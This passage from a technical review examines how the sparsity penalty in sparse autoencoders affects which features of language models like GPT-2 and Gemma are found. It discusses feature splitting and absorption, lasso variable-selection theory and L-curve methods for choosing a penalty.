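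The SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the 768-latent SAE have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error is 3.29 on inputs where the "make sure" latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error differs by only half as much between the two sets of inputs. In all, 657 of the larger SAE's latents have no close match in the smaller one, and adding these novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Part of the error of small dictionaries therefore comes from features they leave out altogether.

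Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE, so the researchers linked each one to the similar latents there and swapped each linked group as a whole. These swaps almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE represented much the same content with fewer active latents. Some of its latents resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as if it had merged them.

Suppose every input is a coloured shape, with three possible colours and three possible shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents per input. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one. Both reconstruct every input exactly, so any pressure towards sparsity favours merging colour and shape into the nine combinations if there is room for them, even though they add no information.

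### Latents made of other latents

To test whether large SAEs contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each of the 49,152 directions with about four of them. It broke the "Einstein" latent down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of the "Einstein" direction may not come from these parts.

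They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic features, and recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. When they used a single latent to classify texts, the best size depended on the dataset. Paulo and Belrose, who regard an SAE as a pragmatically useful decomposition, similarly describe feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories that can themselves be divided further.

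This evidence bears on sparsity only indirectly. Leask and colleagues varied the dictionary size but kept the same sparsity penalty for all the GPT-2 SAEs, whose L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Their results are relevant to sparsity mainly because they explain them by saying that the penalty rewards combinations. That explanation is also consistent with the opposing view. If "blue square" appears only because the penalty is too strong, then "blue" and "square" may be the model's real features, and the SAE has missed them. Leask and colleagues call such combinations undesirable and are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Paulo and Belrose compare SAEs trained with different random seeds, and attribute the differences to the many local optima of the SAE's loss. Their results are good evidence that training doesn't reliably reach one particular dictionary, but they don't show that all the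 dictionaries it reaches are equally good.

### Feature splitting

The main support for this view is feature splitting, in which one broad latent in one SAE becomes several narrower latents in another. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) named the effect. In the paper's best-known example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

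Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting on identifying the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase l and another on words starting with a capital L, with no single latent for both. They trained a classifier on the best latent for each letter, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split if an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. Splits became more common as L0 fell.

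This kind of splitting loses nothing, because the two latents together still cover the letter. Chanin and colleagues say that one latent or two may be more useful depending on the context, which fits the view that sparsity sets the level of description.

### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a more troublesome effect, which they named feature absorption. It arises when one feature (the child) occurs only with another (the parent). For example, the feature for the word "short" occurs only with the feature for "starts with S". Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. If each has one correct latent, an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 latents are active per input.

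If the child's latent instead points along the sum of both directions, and the parent's latent stays off whenever the child is present, the child's latent reconstructs both features by itself and the reconstruction is still perfect. The parent's latent now fires on only 20% of inputs, so the average number of active latents falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. This reduction equals the child's frequency. Because accuracy is unchanged, even a very weak penalty on the number of active latents makes absorption the lower-loss solution. If the number of active latents is fixed, the SAE can use the freed slot to represent something else.

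The researchers trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on artificial data with these frequencies. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only with another, it learned the absorbed solution.

They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. An SAE with an L0 of 59 has a latent that appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but ablation had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the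 "short" latent.

Absorption is much harder to defend as a level of description. "Starts with a capital L" is a finer category than "starts with L", but "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words" is neither finer nor coarser than "starts with S". Anyone who labelled the latent with that exception from its strongest activating examples would mislabel it. Absorption became more common as L0 fell and as dictionaries grew, and the researchers found it in every SAE they tested.

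In the same experiments, latents at a high L0 caught more words than those at a low L0 but were less precise, because they also fired on wrong words. The F1 score was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results varied from letter to letter.

### A latent that split and came back

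Researchers have to choose a level of description if a broad latent is lost whenever a dictionary gets more detailed, but Peng and colleagues argue that the loss is temporary. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They then used single English words to test which latents detected which prefixes. The table shows how often the best "starts with a" latent for Google's Gemini embedding model fired on words beginning with each of four two-letter prefixes.

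| Dictionary size | Active latents allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the broad latent did not fire on most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", and three narrower latents fired on most of them. The direction of the "ab" latent was a mixture of the largest SAE's directions for "ab" and "a", as we would expect from absorption. In the largest SAE, the broad latent reappeared and the narrow ones remained.

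Peng and colleagues explain this with their example of pets, cats and dogs. With one latent for all three features, an SAE learns a blend that fires on every pet. With two latents, it learns the two blended directions described earlier, and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn the features separately.

But the larger SAEs in this experiment also had more active latents, so either change could have brought the broad latent back. The researchers therefore retrained SAEs of three smaller sizes with 128 active latents, as many as the largest had, and the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents.

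This seriously weakens the idea that sparsity sets the level of description, at least where the evidence is splitting. The limit on active latents had hidden the broad category, and a looser limit allowed broad and narrow latents in the same dictionary. In the largest Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent's inputs mostly fell within another's, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. A researcher with such a dictionary can choose the level of description afterwards by choosing which latents to examine.

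The result shows that 32 active latents were too few for these prefixes. It doesn't show that 128 is correct, and the researchers tried no higher limit on the embedding models. They retrained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents, but not the 2,048-latent SAE in the table. Embeddings of single words may also behave differently from a language model's activations in running text. Finally, the researchers measured success by when a latent fires, so the result might settle the categories but not the directions. As in the earlier result on hierarchies, a child's latent can lose some of the parent's direction while the parent's latent fires more strongly to compensate.

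The same doubt applies to the "Einstein" latent. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs all had a similar L0, although the largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest. The larger SAEs may have merged features because they had too few active latents to represent them separately. Retraining those SAEs at a higher L0 would test this.

### Concepts that fill several dimensions

Another argument against a unique dictionary doesn't depend on splitting. All the theory so far assumes that a feature is a single direction, but some concepts don't seem to fit that assumption. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. In its activations, the days of the week lie around a loop, and colours lie on a curved surface on which hue runs in a circle. When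 they moved an activation gradually between neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the shape seems to matter to the computation.

Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, as on a 24-hour clock face. Activations can't be negative, so an SAE could use four latents that point up, down, left and right, and it would need at most two of them to reconstruct any time exactly. Rotating all four by 10 degrees, or any other angle, leaves L0 and reconstruction error unchanged, so neither measure gives a reason to prefer one dictionary over the other. If only one latent can be active at a time, the best dictionary might instead have 24 latents, one for each hour, with a squared error of at most about 1.7% of the vector's squared length. Researchers could therefore report four directions or 24 hours, depending on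 how many active latents they allowed, and both would be correct descriptions of the same circle.

The uniqueness theorem in the previous section doesn't rule this out. It assumes that every small set of feature directions is linearly independent, which fails when three of them lie in a plane.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that such choices help to explain why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for this in SAEs for GPT-2. The latents that rarely reappeared with a new seed still tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional part of activation space, as if each run had used different axes for it. But that part had an effective dimension of more than 450, about 60% of the full space, which is far too large for a single concept like the time of day. It may be a mixture of many things.

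Even for curved concepts, some sparsity settings work better than others. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs with different numbers of active latents. A small, fixed group of latents described each shape best when about four latents were active. With fewer, the SAE split shapes among unrelated groups of latents, and with more, many redundant latents fired at every point. These results favour a particular range of L0, but not a particular set of axes.

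The researchers trained five SAE designs on Llama with sparsity levels of 64, 128 and 256, and found that describing a shape took, on average, many more latents than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that followed the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The researchers conclude that groups of latents are the right thing to interpret, and propose finding these groups by looking at which latents fire together and which exclude each other.

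Peng and colleagues reply that single-direction features can also produce curved shapes. They took 12 month-related latents from their largest SAE and measured how strongly each fired on the 366 dates of the year. These activations alone reproduced the curved arrangement of the dates, so a circle does not rule out single-direction features. However, they chose the latents by exploring the data, and other sets of latents might have reproduced the circle equally well.

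### One dictionary for several sparsity budgets

If different questions call for different levels of sparsity, training a separate SAE for each is expensive, and their latents may not correspond. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, propose a design that avoids both problems. Their HierarchicalTopK SAE learns to reconstruct its input from the strongest latent alone, from the strongest two, and so on up to a maximum $K$, with the loss

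$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|x-\hat{x}_j\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ most active latents. Each reconstruction only adds one term to the previous one, so a running total gives all of them in a single pass, and training takes about as long as for an ordinary TopK SAE.

On Gemma 2 2B, one such SAE with a $K$ of 128 reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained separately at different sparsity levels. Reducing the number of active latents in an ordinary SAE after training works much less well. When Balagansky and colleagues did this to TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with 128 active latents, many more of the latents almost stopped firing than in the HierarchicalTopK SAE. The HierarchicalTopK SAE also had nearly the same interpretability score at 32 active latents as at 128, whereas the ordinary designs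 scored lower at 128 than at 32. The interpretability scores came from an automated test, and the experiments covered only one model.

This is practical for someone who wants to choose L0 after training, but the choice then only sets how many latents from the same dictionary describe an input. For a given input, the 32 latents in the shorter description are always among the 128 in the longer one. Lowering the budget drops the weakest latents and never replaces several narrow ones with a broad one. Because the method guarantees this overlap, agreement between budgets is not evidence that the latents match the model's own features.

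Averaging over budgets may spread the errors of a low L0 to the whole dictionary. In the earlier two-feature example, the best equal tilt was 22.5 degrees with one active latent. If the loss is averaged over budgets of one and two, the best tilt is still about 13 degrees. Including the larger budget reduces the pressure to mix features but doesn't remove it. Both budgets share one dictionary, so the latents stay mixed even when the user chooses a budget of two.

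## The view that only structure found at many penalties should be reported

Under the third view, researchers should report only the features and circuits that keep appearing as they vary the sparsity setting. This would make the choice of setting matter less, whereas under the other two views researchers should look for the one correct L0 or choose among several useful ones by purpose. The third view draws heavily on statisticians' experience with the lasso, which can select the wrong variables at every penalty, even when the data contain no noise.

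### Why the selected set changes

In the earlier lasso example the predictors were perpendicular, so each had its own cut-off. When predictors are correlated, whether the lasso selects one can depend on the others. If every predictor has unit length, then at a penalty $\lambda$ the dot product of each selected predictor with the residual (the part of $y$ that the fit leaves unexplained) is exactly $\lambda$ in absolute value, and for each unselected predictor it is at most $\lambda$.

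At a very large penalty, no variable is in the model and the residual is $y$ itself. As the analyst lowers $\lambda$, the predictor most correlated with $y$ enters first. Its entry changes the residual and therefore the other predictors' dot products with the residual, so which variable enters next depends on which are already in. The selected variables can change along the regularization path even though the true coefficients don't, because the analyst leaves less of $y$ unexplained as $\lambda$ falls, and different predictors are good at explaining different amounts of it.

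### A decoy that enters first

Suppose $y = x_1 + x_2$ exactly, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated. A third predictor, $x_3$, plays no role in producing $y$ but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two. Its dot product with $y$ is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a dot product of 1 with $y$. Therefore $x_3$ enters first, at $\lambda = 1.2$, with a coefficient of $1.2 - \lambda$.

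While the decoy is alone in the model, the dot product of $x_1$ with the residual is

$$1 - 0.6\,(1.2 - \lambda) = 0.28 + 0.6\lambda.$$

This is below $\lambda$ until $\lambda$ falls to 0.7, when $x_1$ and $x_2$ enter together. For every smaller penalty the solution is

$$\hat\beta_1 = \hat\beta_2 = 1 - \tfrac{10}{7}\lambda, \qquad \hat\beta_3 = \tfrac{5}{7}\lambda \approx 0.71\lambda.$$

| Penalty | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (decoy) | Selected |
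|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | decoy only |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | decoy only |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | all three |
| 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | all three |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | the correct pair |

No positive penalty selects the correct pair. A penalty of zero does, but only because the example has no noise. With noisy data, a penalty of zero gives ordinary least squares, which almost never sets a coefficient to exactly zero. The decoy also stays in the model over a wider range of penalties than the true variables do, so persistence along a single path doesn't prove that a variable belongs in the model.

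If we change the example slightly to $y = x_1 + x_2 - 0.1x_3$, then as the penalty decreases, $x_3$ enters the model at 1.1 with a positive coefficient, drops out at 0.14, and returns at about 0.013 with a negative coefficient. Analysts using different penalties could report that $x_3$ raises $y$, has no effect on it, or lowers it.

Penalizing the number of variables instead of the size of their coefficients also changes the answer. With one variable allowed, the best choice in the original example is the decoy, which leaves a squared error of 0.56, compared with 1 for either true variable. With two allowed, the best choice is the two true variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which fit perfectly, so raising the limit from one to two replaces the entire selected set.

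### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso can find the right variables. Suppose it has selected only $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example. It shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda$, which leaves a residual of $\lambda x_1 + \lambda x_2$. The decoy's dot product with that residual is $1.2\lambda$. This exceeds $\lambda$, the most it could be for the decoy to stay out of the model, so the decoy enters. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't prevent this, because the dot product and the limit both scale with $\lambda$.

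The general rule, which they call the irrepresentable condition, is that every irrelevant predictor must satisfy

$$\left|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\text{sign}(\beta_1)\right| < 1.$$

Here $C_{11}$ holds the correlations among the relevant predictors, $C_{21}$ holds the correlations between the irrelevant predictors and the relevant ones, and $\text{sign}(\beta_1)$ lists the signs of the true coefficients. The product $C_{21}C_{11}^{-1}$ gives the coefficients from a regression of each irrelevant predictor on the relevant ones. In the example both coefficients are 0.6, so the left-hand side is 1.2. If $y$ were $x_1 - x_2$, the left-hand side would be $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, and the decoy would never enter the model.

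Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed number of predictors and a growing sample, this condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right variables with the right signs. If the condition holds with some margin and the penalty is suitable, the probability of correct selection approaches 1. If the condition keeps failing as the sample grows, that probability does not approach 1, even if an analyst picks the best penalty on the path after seeing the data.

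The condition can be hard to meet. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices for 32 predictors and found that 83% of them satisfied it when 4 predictors were relevant, 22% when 8 were, and about 1% when 16 were. With 256 predictors, 64 of them relevant, none of 1,000 matrices satisfied it. These matrices contain fairly strong correlations, and the condition is more likely to hold when correlations are weaker. It is guaranteed to hold if all correlations are below $1/(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of relevant predictors.

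That guarantee is of little use for SAEs. For it to cover an activation vector with 50 active features, the cosines between decoder directions would have to be below about 0.01, and even random directions in GPT-2 Small typically overlap more than that. The lasso may still do better than the guarantee suggests, since overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel.

### False variables without correlation

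The lasso can select false variables before it has found all the true ones, even when predictors are independent and effects are strong. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent predictors. They gave 200 predictors a coefficient of 4, which is large compared with the noise, and the rest a coefficient of zero. Ranking the predictors by their least-squares coefficients puts the 200 true ones at the top almost every time. Over 100 repetitions, the lasso selected on average about 32 true variables before its first false one. By the time it had found all 200, about 15% of the selected variables were false.

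Their theorem assumes independent Gaussian predictors, numbers of observations and predictors that grow in proportion, and a fixed fraction of nonzero coefficients, however small. Under these assumptions, if the lasso finds a given share of the true variables, at least a certain share of the variables it selects are false. This holds for every penalty above an arbitrarily small minimum, even one chosen after looking at the data. It also holds without any noise and however large the effects are. The theorem doesn't contradict Zhao and Yu's guarantees, which apply when the relevant variables are few compared with the amount of data. Still, with 250 observations and only 18 relevant variables out of 1,000, on average about 13% of the variables the lasso had selected were false by the time it found all 18.

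The cause is again shrinkage, which leaves part of each selected variable's effect in the residual. With many such variables, the leftovers act like noise, and some irrelevant predictors correlate with them by chance. Su and colleagues show that if all the nonzero coefficients are equal and very large, a suitable penalty on the number of variables finds nearly all the true variables and almost no false ones. But finding that solution may require searching through an enormous number of subsets.

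### Sparsity against stability

An analyst can vary the data as well as the penalty. In *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove that an algorithm can't be both sparse and stable. An algorithm is stable, roughly, if changing one training example hardly changes how well the fitted model predicts. Their theorem implies that the lasso can't be stable, whereas ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, is stable but not sparse.

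Sparsity can conflict with stability when two predictors are nearly identical. Ridge regression gives them nearly equal weight, so small changes in the data make little difference. A sparse method is supposed to drop one of them, but a small change in the data, even a single new observation, may change which one it drops.

This result describes what can go wrong in general, and particular data sets may not have the problem. *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* gives sufficient conditions for the lasso to be stable under small changes to the data. A similar distinction applies to changes in the penalty. *The distribution of the Lasso* (2018) points out that the lasso's objective is convex but not strongly convex, so it can be almost flat in some directions. A small change in $\lambda$ might therefore move the solution a long way. Yet for random Gaussian predictors,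 the paper proves that the overall distribution of the estimates is stable when $\lambda$ changes, though this doesn't settle which individual variables are in the model.

Some statisticians conclude that a single list of variables should not be reported. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) argues that it is misleading to give an expert one subset and call everything else irrelevant when other subsets do equally well. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes that if $X_1$ and $X_2$ can replace each other, and so can $X_3$ and $X_4$, the analyst should report all four ways of choosing one variable from each pair and say which variables are substitutes. Counting how often each variable appears would hide this structure, because each of the four might appear in only half of the fits. A strict persistence rule could then reject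 all of them, although every fit contains one variable from each pair.

### From regression to interpretability

Bin Yu, who wrote the 2006 paper with Peng Zhao, later argued for stability as a general standard in data analysis. In *Veridical Data Science* (2020), Yu and Karl Kumbier propose the principles of predictability, computability and stability. Stability requires analysts to check whether their conclusions survive reasonable changes to the data, the model and their own judgement calls, which would include choosing a sparsity penalty by eye.

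Applying this to neural networks takes an extra step, because the first feature from one training run need not be related to the first feature from another, as Sankaran (2021) notes in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*. Sankaran therefore separates two kinds of stability. Subspace stability means that the features from different runs span nearly the same space, perhaps with different axes. Selection stability is the fraction of runs that select a given feature after a rotation has aligned the axes. With enough training data, the subspaces were often stable even though the individual features were not.

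Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report whether SAE features are stable, meaning that independent training runs produce the same ones. They argue that circuits built from features that change between runs are "inherently suspect". They also argue that st
able features make an SAE more useful, even for people who see it as only a useful decomposition.

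Their measure compares two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$, each with $n$ latents. It pairs the latents one to one so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, then averages over the pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}}\,\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\cos(a_i, a'_j)\right|.$$

The abbreviation stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. Two identical dictionaries score 1, even if their latents are in a different order. Song and colleagues trained several SAE designs on Pythia-160M with three random seeds and on Gemma 2 2B with two.

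| SAE design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

They conclude from the TopK scores that a consistency of about 0.80 is attainable. This is more encouraging than earlier reports that as few as 30% of a standard SAE's latents reappear with a new seed, but the two figures are not directly comparable, since one is an average similarity and the other counts matches above a threshold. Similarity also varied widely between latents. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, it averaged 0.96 for the most frequently active latents and 0.51 for the rarest. About 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model compared written explanations of the two latents in a sample of these pairs and rated the explanations' similarity at 8.3 out of 10 on average. For pairs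 with a similarity between 0.34 and 0.58, the average rating was 4.1.

Song and colleagues changed the random seed but kept the sparsity setting fixed. The 0.80 therefore measures stability across seeds, not whether an SAE with 20 active latents has the same features as one with 80. They also picked the sparsity setting with the highest consistency for each design. For TopK on Pythia-160M, this was 20 active latents, the lowest number they tried, so consistency may peak at an even lower number.

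They do vary sparsity on artificial data with 40 features, of which 8 are active on each input. The SAE's latents matched the true features best when it also used 8 per input. The match fell sharply with fewer latents and more slowly with more, so they recommend using slightly too many rather than too few. But their activations had only 8 dimensions, where almost any 8 directions can reconstruct any vector. The classical uniqueness result doesn't apply, because it requires every set of 16 directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 8 dimensions. Two unrelated dictionaries would also match fairly well by chance in so few dimensions.

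Their other simulations show that SAEs can recover the true features well without being consistent with one another. With twice as many latents as true features, the SAEs matched the truth with a score of 0.95 but matched one another with only 0.77, because several latents were good versions of the same feature and the pairing between runs was partly arbitrary. Song and colleagues also warn that high consistency together with poor reconstruction may mean that the SAE is too sparse and has reliably found an incomplete set of features. Choosing the most consistent setting could therefore favour SAEs that miss features.

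It is natural to extend this standard from seeds to penalties, but the extended standard is stricter. A random seed has nothing to do with the model under study, so a feature that depends on it is hard to defend. Changing the penalty, however, may change the level of description. When the base64 latent split into three narrower ones, for example, a strict matching rule might have counted the original as lost, although the three together still covered the same text. Those who think sparsity sets the level of description could accept Song and colleagues' proposal and still object to discarding every feature that appears at only some penalties.

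### How far the lasso carries over

The lasso results apply most directly when the dictionary is fixed, because finding a code is then a lasso problem. In the earlier decoy example, a vector is the sum of two perpendicular feature directions, and the dictionary also contains a third direction with a cosine of 0.6 to each. The coefficients are all non-negative, so an SAE code could take the same values. An encoder that minimized the L1 objective exactly would use only the decoy latent at penalties from 0.7 to 1.2, and all three latents below 0.7. A researcher would see a latent firing on an input that doesn't contain its feature.

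In Su and colleagues' simulations with independent predictors, false variables tended to enter well before the last true ones once the number of relevant variables exceeded about $n/(2\log p)$, for $n$ observations and $p$ predictors. If GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions are treated as observations and a dictionary's 49,152 latents as predictors, this threshold is about 36 active latents. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on that model had L0s of 35 to 44, close to the threshold. The calculation is only a rough guide to when SAEs might have the same problem, because learned decoder directions are not independent random vectors.

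SAE encoders also don't solve the lasso exactly. They compute the code in a single pass, and designs such as TopK and JumpReLU have no L1 penalty. Standard L1 SAEs had the lowest consistency on both models in Song and colleagues' comparison, which fits the lasso results. But Gated SAEs, which they also trained with an L1 penalty, were much more consistent, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation.

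The comparison with the lasso fails once training changes the dictionary too. The lasso's objective is convex, so the average of any two optimal solutions is also optimal. An SAE's loss doesn't have this property. If an SAE has two latents that point along the features $f_1$ and $f_2$, swapping the latents gives an equally good SAE. But in the average of the two SAEs, both latents point along $f_1 + f_2$, and the SAE can't reconstruct either feature alone. The loss therefore has separate minima, and the random seed affects which one training reaches.

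As a result, SAEs have no single regularization path. The lasso gives the same fitted values at each penalty whatever order the penalties are computed in, but an SAE's solution depends on the path training took. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiment, an SAE found the correct features when its L0 fell to the right value during training, but not when it rose to the same value. A researcher who followed latents from one penalty to the next could therefore get different results when raising the penalty than when lowering it.

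The lasso can select a wrong predictor from a fixed set, but an SAE learns its directions, so decoys can also arise when the directions themselves change. A decoder direction can start out correct and turn into a blend of features when L0 is too low, as in the earlier two-feature example. The versions of a latent at two different penalties may then have a cosine similarity of, say, 0.8, and whether that latent has persisted is partly a matter of convention.

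A comparison between penalties also needs a baseline for how much SAEs differ when only the seed changes. Suppose a TopK SAE with 20 active latents and another with 40 have a PW-MCC of 0.78. If two SAEs with 20 active latents and different seeds score 0.82, changing the sparsity made little difference beyond the usual variation between runs. If they score 0.95, most of the disagreement comes from the change in sparsity. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with one SAE at each setting, so a fair test of persistence needs several seeds at every penalty.

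## Choosing a penalty from the data with the L-curve and cross-validation

If the data could determine the right penalty, it would matter much less that other penalties give different results. Numerical analysts and statisticians have worked for decades on how to choose a penalty from data, and two of their best-known methods are the L-curve and generalized cross-validation. Both are used to find a penalty that recovers a signal or predicts new data well, which is a different goal from finding the right variables.

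### The corner of the L-curve

The L-curve comes from the study of inverse problems, in which someone tries to recover a signal $x$ from indirect, noisy measurements $b \approx Ax$. Sharpening a blurred image is an example. Blurring almost erases fine detail, so undoing it means magnifying the fine detail enormously, along with any noise. Tikhonov regularization, which statisticians call ridge regression, limits the damage by minimizing

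$$\|Ax-b\|_2^2+\lambda^2\|x\|_2^2.$$

This penalty keeps the solution small rather than sparse, but the difficulty of choosing $\lambda$ is much the same.

Hansen's *The L-curve and its use in the numerical treatment of inverse problems* explains the method by splitting the signal into components. Each component's singular value $\sigma$ measures how strongly it shows up in the measurements. Regularization multiplies each component of the unpenalized solution by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda^2)$, which is close to 1 if $\sigma$ is well above $\lambda$ and close to 0 if it is well below. As $\lambda$ falls, components enter gradually, strongest first. The early ones are mostly signal, so the residual shrinks quickly while the size of the solution levels off. Once the components entering are mostly noise, the solution grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$ and the residual barely improves.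 In one of Hansen's examples, lowering $\lambda$ from 2 to 0.02 cut the residual norm from 6.86 to 0.062, but lowering $\lambda$ further to 0.003 only cut the norm to 0.061.

On a plot with the logarithm of the residual norm along the bottom and the logarithm of the solution norm up the side, these two stages form a flat line and a steep one, like the letter L. In 1992 Hansen proposed using the value of $\lambda$ at the corner. Hansen and O'Leary (1993), in *The Use of the L-Curve in the Regularization of Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, then defined the corner as the point of greatest curvature,

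$$\kappa = 2\,\frac{\hat\rho'\hat\eta''-\hat\rho''\hat\eta'}{\left((\hat\rho')^2+(\hat\eta')^2\right)^{3/2}},$$

where $\hat\rho$ and $\hat\eta$ are the logarithms of the squared residual norm and the squared solution norm, and the primes denote derivatives with respect to $\lambda$.

The logarithms are essential because on ordinary axes the Tikhonov curve bends the same way whatever the data. Hansen and O'Leary also considered truncation, which keeps the $k$ strongest components and drops the rest, much as a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents. On ordinary axes, the slopes of the truncation curve depend only on $A$, so its shape can't be used to distinguish signal from noise. This is also a reason to be cautious about elbows in plots of SAE reconstruction error. Truncation gives separate points rather than a smooth curve, and clusters of points can create small, meaningless bends. Hansen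 and O'Leary therefore smoothed each point by fitting a line to five neighbours before looking for the corner. Five or six SAEs trained at different sparsity levels would be too few to do this.

Kindermann and Raik (2019), in *A simplified L-curve method as error estimator*, show more simply what the corner measures. They write $\alpha$ for $\lambda^2$ and $\eta$ for the squared norm of the solution, and split the curvature into several factors. Only one of these can become large, and it is large when

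$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,\frac{\eta'(\alpha)}{\eta(\alpha)}$$

is small. This quantity is half the percentage by which $\eta$ falls when $\alpha$ rises by 1%. The corner is therefore roughly the penalty at which the size of the solution depends least on the penalty. That makes the L-curve a kind of persistence test, although the overall size of a solution can hold steady while its components change.

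### When the corner is in the wrong place

Hansen discusses two objections to the method, both published in 1996. In one, Martin Hanke showed that the method fails when the true signal is very smooth, meaning that a few strong components account for almost all of it. The choice of $\lambda$ gets worse as the signal gets smoother.

Hansen illustrates this with two signals in a test problem with 64 unknowns. For a mildly smooth signal, the corner gave a $\lambda$ of about 0.000012, while the value with the smallest error was 0.000038. For a much smoother signal, the corner gave about 0.000017, while the smallest error was at about 0.022, more than a thousand times larger. The best solution for that signal used only four components, because noise dominated all the later ones. But the corner appears only where noise starts to increase the solution's norm noticeably, and the fifth to tenth components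 were too small to do that. The corner therefore didn't appear until the solution included about ten components, after noise had already made it less accurate.

Fit and recovery also conflicted in this example. The solution with the best recovery left a residual about ten times the size of the noise, and only the solution at the corner of the L-curve left a residual that looked like random noise. An analyst who checked the residuals would probably have preferred the corner solution, despite its worse recovery.

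The other objection, from Curtis Vogel, is that the corner's penalty can become too strong as the number of measurements and unknowns grows. In the case he studied, the best $\lambda$ keeps falling but the corner's $\lambda$ hardly moves. Hansen replied with simulations of up to 100,000 unknowns, in which the corner's $\lambda$ stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the best value in Vogel's case and within a factor of about 2 under a different noise model. He added that the measuring equipment often fixes the size of a problem anyway. This is a reasonable defence against Vogel's objection but not Hanke's, and Hansen wrote that it was unclear how often very smooth signals occur in practice.

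### Bakushinskii's theorem

Anatoly Bakushinskii proved that for ill-posed problems, in which tiny changes in the data can correspond to large changes in the solution, no rule that chooses the penalty from the data alone is guaranteed to converge in the worst case. This includes both the L-curve and generalized cross-validation. A rule converges in the worst case if the recovered signal approaches the true one as the noise shrinks to zero, whatever form the noise takes.

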